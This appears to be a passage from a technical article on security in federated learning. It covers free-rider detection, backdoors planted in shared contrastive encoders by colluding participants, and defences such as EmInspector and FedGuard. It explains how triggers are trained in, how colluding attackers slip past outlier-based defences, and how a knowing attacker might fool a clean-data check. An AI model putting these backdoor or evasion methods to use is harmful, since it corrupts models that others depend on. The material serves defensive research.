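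When nobody was free-riding, S2-WEF flagged 9% of honest participants on Adult and 10% on CIFAR-10. With ten participants, that is about one false alarm per round. With one free-rider on CIFAR-10, it flagged fewer than 1% of honest participants. Excluding honest participants reduced accuracy only slightly in these tests, but it could matter more if participants are paid for their contributions.

A participant with a broken sensor would probably pass, because it trains as instructed and its counts come from real training steps. This method detects missing work rather than missing information. A free-rider might also use its own honest rounds to learn how to forge realistic counts. Nakamura suggests choosing the layer at random each time, which would force a forger to prepare counts for many layers.

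Simulating the cheat could be useful in Osmotic Learning, where a participant can send back old context embeddings as its own. The diffuser also has those embeddings, so it could check whether any participant's messages match them more closely than they would under honest training.

### Backdoors that leave accuracy unchanged

Malicious participants can plant a backdoor in the shared encoder by training their own encoders to embed any input with a hidden trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, close to examples of a target class. They also train their encoders to treat ordinary inputs normally. After averaging, the shared encoder may embed a picture of a cat with the patch close to pictures of trucks. Any classifier built on that encoder then labels the cat a truck, while accuracy on ordinary images stays normal.

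*BAGEL* (2023) demonstrated backdoor attacks on federated contrastive learning. Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, describe it as the first systematic study of the subject. *BAGEL* tested two forms of attack, and the decentralised one was harder to defend against.

A backdoor attack can be hard to detect from accuracy on clean images. In *EmInspector*, Qian, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained an encoder with 25 participants, each holding 2,000 unlabelled images. When 20% of participants were malicious, 96.9% of CIFAR-10 images with the trigger were classified as the target class, up from 13.0% before the attack. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 0.2 points.

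Simply adding bad images to a participant's data had minimal effect. Qian and colleagues attribute this to averaging and to the random alterations that contrastive learning applies to every image. The result suggests that participants that follow the protocol with corrupted data do little harm, but it may not hold for other forms of training. Kuniyilh and Machacy cite an attack on a centrally trained contrastive model in which poisoning less than 0.1% of the data was enough.

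### Encoders that agree too closely

Seven existing defences, including Krum and the trimmed mean, failed against the backdoors on CIFAR-10. When the malicious participants all used the same trigger, between 99.4% and 100% of triggered images were still classified as the target class. Nearly all of the defences look for participants that differ from the majority, and the malicious encoders didn't. Krum failed on every triggered image, probably because it favours tight clusters and the malicious messages formed one.

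When Qian and colleagues gave the same image to all the encoders, the malicious ones produced embeddings that were unusually similar to each other and lay within the range of the honest encoders' embeddings. Honest encoders vary because each is trained on different images with different random alterations. The malicious encoders vary less because they are all trained toward the same goal and to stay close to the same clean model.

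Their detector, EmInspector, therefore looks for participants whose embeddings are too similar to everyone else's. For each test image, the server adds up the cosine similarities between a participant's embedding and all the others. The participant gains a point if its total is at least as high as both the mean and the median total, and otherwise loses one. After 100 images, the server excludes every participant with a positive score. The images need no labels, and ten were enough on CIFAR-10.

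Suppose two of ten participants are malicious. The similarity is 0.80 between any two honest embeddings, 0.85 between an honest and a malicious one, and 0.98 between the two malicious ones. Each honest participant's similarities to the other nine then add up to 7.30, and each malicious participant's add up to 7.78. Only the malicious participants exceed the mean of 7.40 and gain a point.

EmInspector reduced the share of triggered CIFAR-10 images classified as the target class to 17.7%. In another test, it caught every malicious participant, whether they made up 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the group. It still caught them when each used a different example of the target class or a different clean model as its guide.

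False alarms are again most common when no participant is malicious. In that case, EmInspector flagged 35% of the honest participants. The rate fell to 20% when 10% of the group was malicious, 5% when 20% was, and zero when 40% was. Removing the 35% reduced accuracy by only 0.4 points, presumably because EmInspector removes the most typical participants and the others can replace them. Two hospitals with nearly identical patients would also risk being flagged, while a Maverick should be fairly safe.

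*IPBA* (2025) presents a less visible backdoor for federated self-supervised learning that evaded several existing detectors. *DEFUSE* (2026) checks encoders, although not in a federated setting, by using a public image generator to turn an embedding back into a picture and comparing the result with the original. If a picture of a cat comes back as a truck, something is wrong with the embedding. This check doesn't compare participants, so agreement among attackers doesn't affect it. Kuniyilh and Machacy still describe defences for contrastive learning as largely heuristic and often ineffective against attackers that adapt to them.

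### Why one outlier test can't catch both

Noise participants have low similarity to the group, colluding participants have high similarity, and honest participants fall in between. If a server removes the participants with the lowest similarity, it catches the noise but misses the backdoor, and it also removes Mavericks. Removing those with the highest similarity catches the backdoor instead of the noise.

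Running both tests is better, but each kind of bad participant can make the other harder to detect. In the example with ten encoders, suppose two of the eight honest participants are replaced by broken sensors whose embeddings have zero similarity to everyone else's. The honest totals drop to 5.70 and the malicious ones to 6.08. The broken sensors pull the mean down to 4.64, so the median of 5.70 becomes the cut-off, and EmInspector gives the honest participants a point too. In practice the honest totals would vary, and about half of them would exceed the cut-off for any one image, while those of the broken sensors never would.

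A participant's total similarity to the others is harder to interpret when some participants share the same kind of unrelated data. Several tide gauges would agree closely with each other and hardly at all with the road sensors, so whether their totals were high or low would depend on how many there were. The full table of pairwise similarities would be more helpful than the totals because it would show the tide gauges as a separate block, but it couldn't show on its own which block was useful.

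### When most participants are malicious

All these comparisons use the group as the standard, so like the robust rules, they need an honest majority. *FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of clean, labelled data as the standard instead. The server gives every participant the same few images and requires each one to include many copies of them in its training data. A model trained on these images should label them correctly and confidently. If someone has tampered with the model, its confidence should drop.

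Before training starts, the server creates 100 practice models, some honest and some damaged by known attacks. It compares each model's predictions with those of an honest reference model by computing the average squared difference across all class probabilities and the average difference in the probability of the correct class. The server then trains a simple classifier on these two numbers to tell honest models from damaged ones, and uses it to check every participant in every round of the real training.

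Jiang and colleagues tested this with 30 participants, 90% of them malicious, and seven kinds of attack in every round. The table shows accuracy in percent when the participants' data were very uneven. Loss-based rejection drops the updates that perform worst on clean data. FLTrust also relies on clean data and favours updates that point in the same direction as the server's own update.

| Dataset | Median | FLTrust | Loss-based rejection | FedGuard | Plain average, no attackers |
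|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 64.0 | 27.4 | 9.6 | 92.9 | 97.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 56.1 | 46.6 | 9.8 | 84.3 | 85.9 |
| Traffic signs | 0.3 | 0.3 | 86.7 | 87.3 | 99.2 |

FedGuard was the only method that worked on all three datasets, though loss-based rejection did almost as well on traffic signs. The clean set contained 0.01% of each dataset, or about seven images for MNIST and five for the traffic signs, which come in 43 types. The other two methods that use clean data used the same few images and would probably do better with more.

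The server learns from the practice models to recognise known attacks. An attacker that knows about the check could train carefully on the server's images and tamper with everything else. A participant with pure noise might pass without trying, since a network can memorise seven images after training on them hundreds of times. Honest participants could also fail the check. Jiang and colleagues note that adding noise to updates for privacy lowers a model's confidence much as an attack does.

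The table below lists the main signs, including two from the experiments with Osmotic Learning and the model of its alignment step.

| Sign | Likely cause | Harmless explanation | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clear diagonal in the similarity matrix | Random data | Weakly related data, or wrong timestamps | Embeddings for the same moment |
| High similarity between all moments | Collapse or shrinkage | Data that hardly change | Variation within each participant's embeddings |
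| Final-layer update in few directions | Free-rider with little data | Few classes, possibly rare ones | SpectralFed |
| Weak evidence for every class | Free-rider with little data | Model that learns slowly | CELM |
| Update unlike the average | Noise or a crude fake | Maverick | CGSV, deviation score |
| Update like the last shared change | Free-rider that has stopped training | Chance resemblance | Mimicry score |
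| Unusually similar embeddings of test images | Coordinated backdoor | Very typical or duplicate data | EmInspector |
| Low confidence on the server's images | Tampered model | Noise added for privacy | FedGuard |
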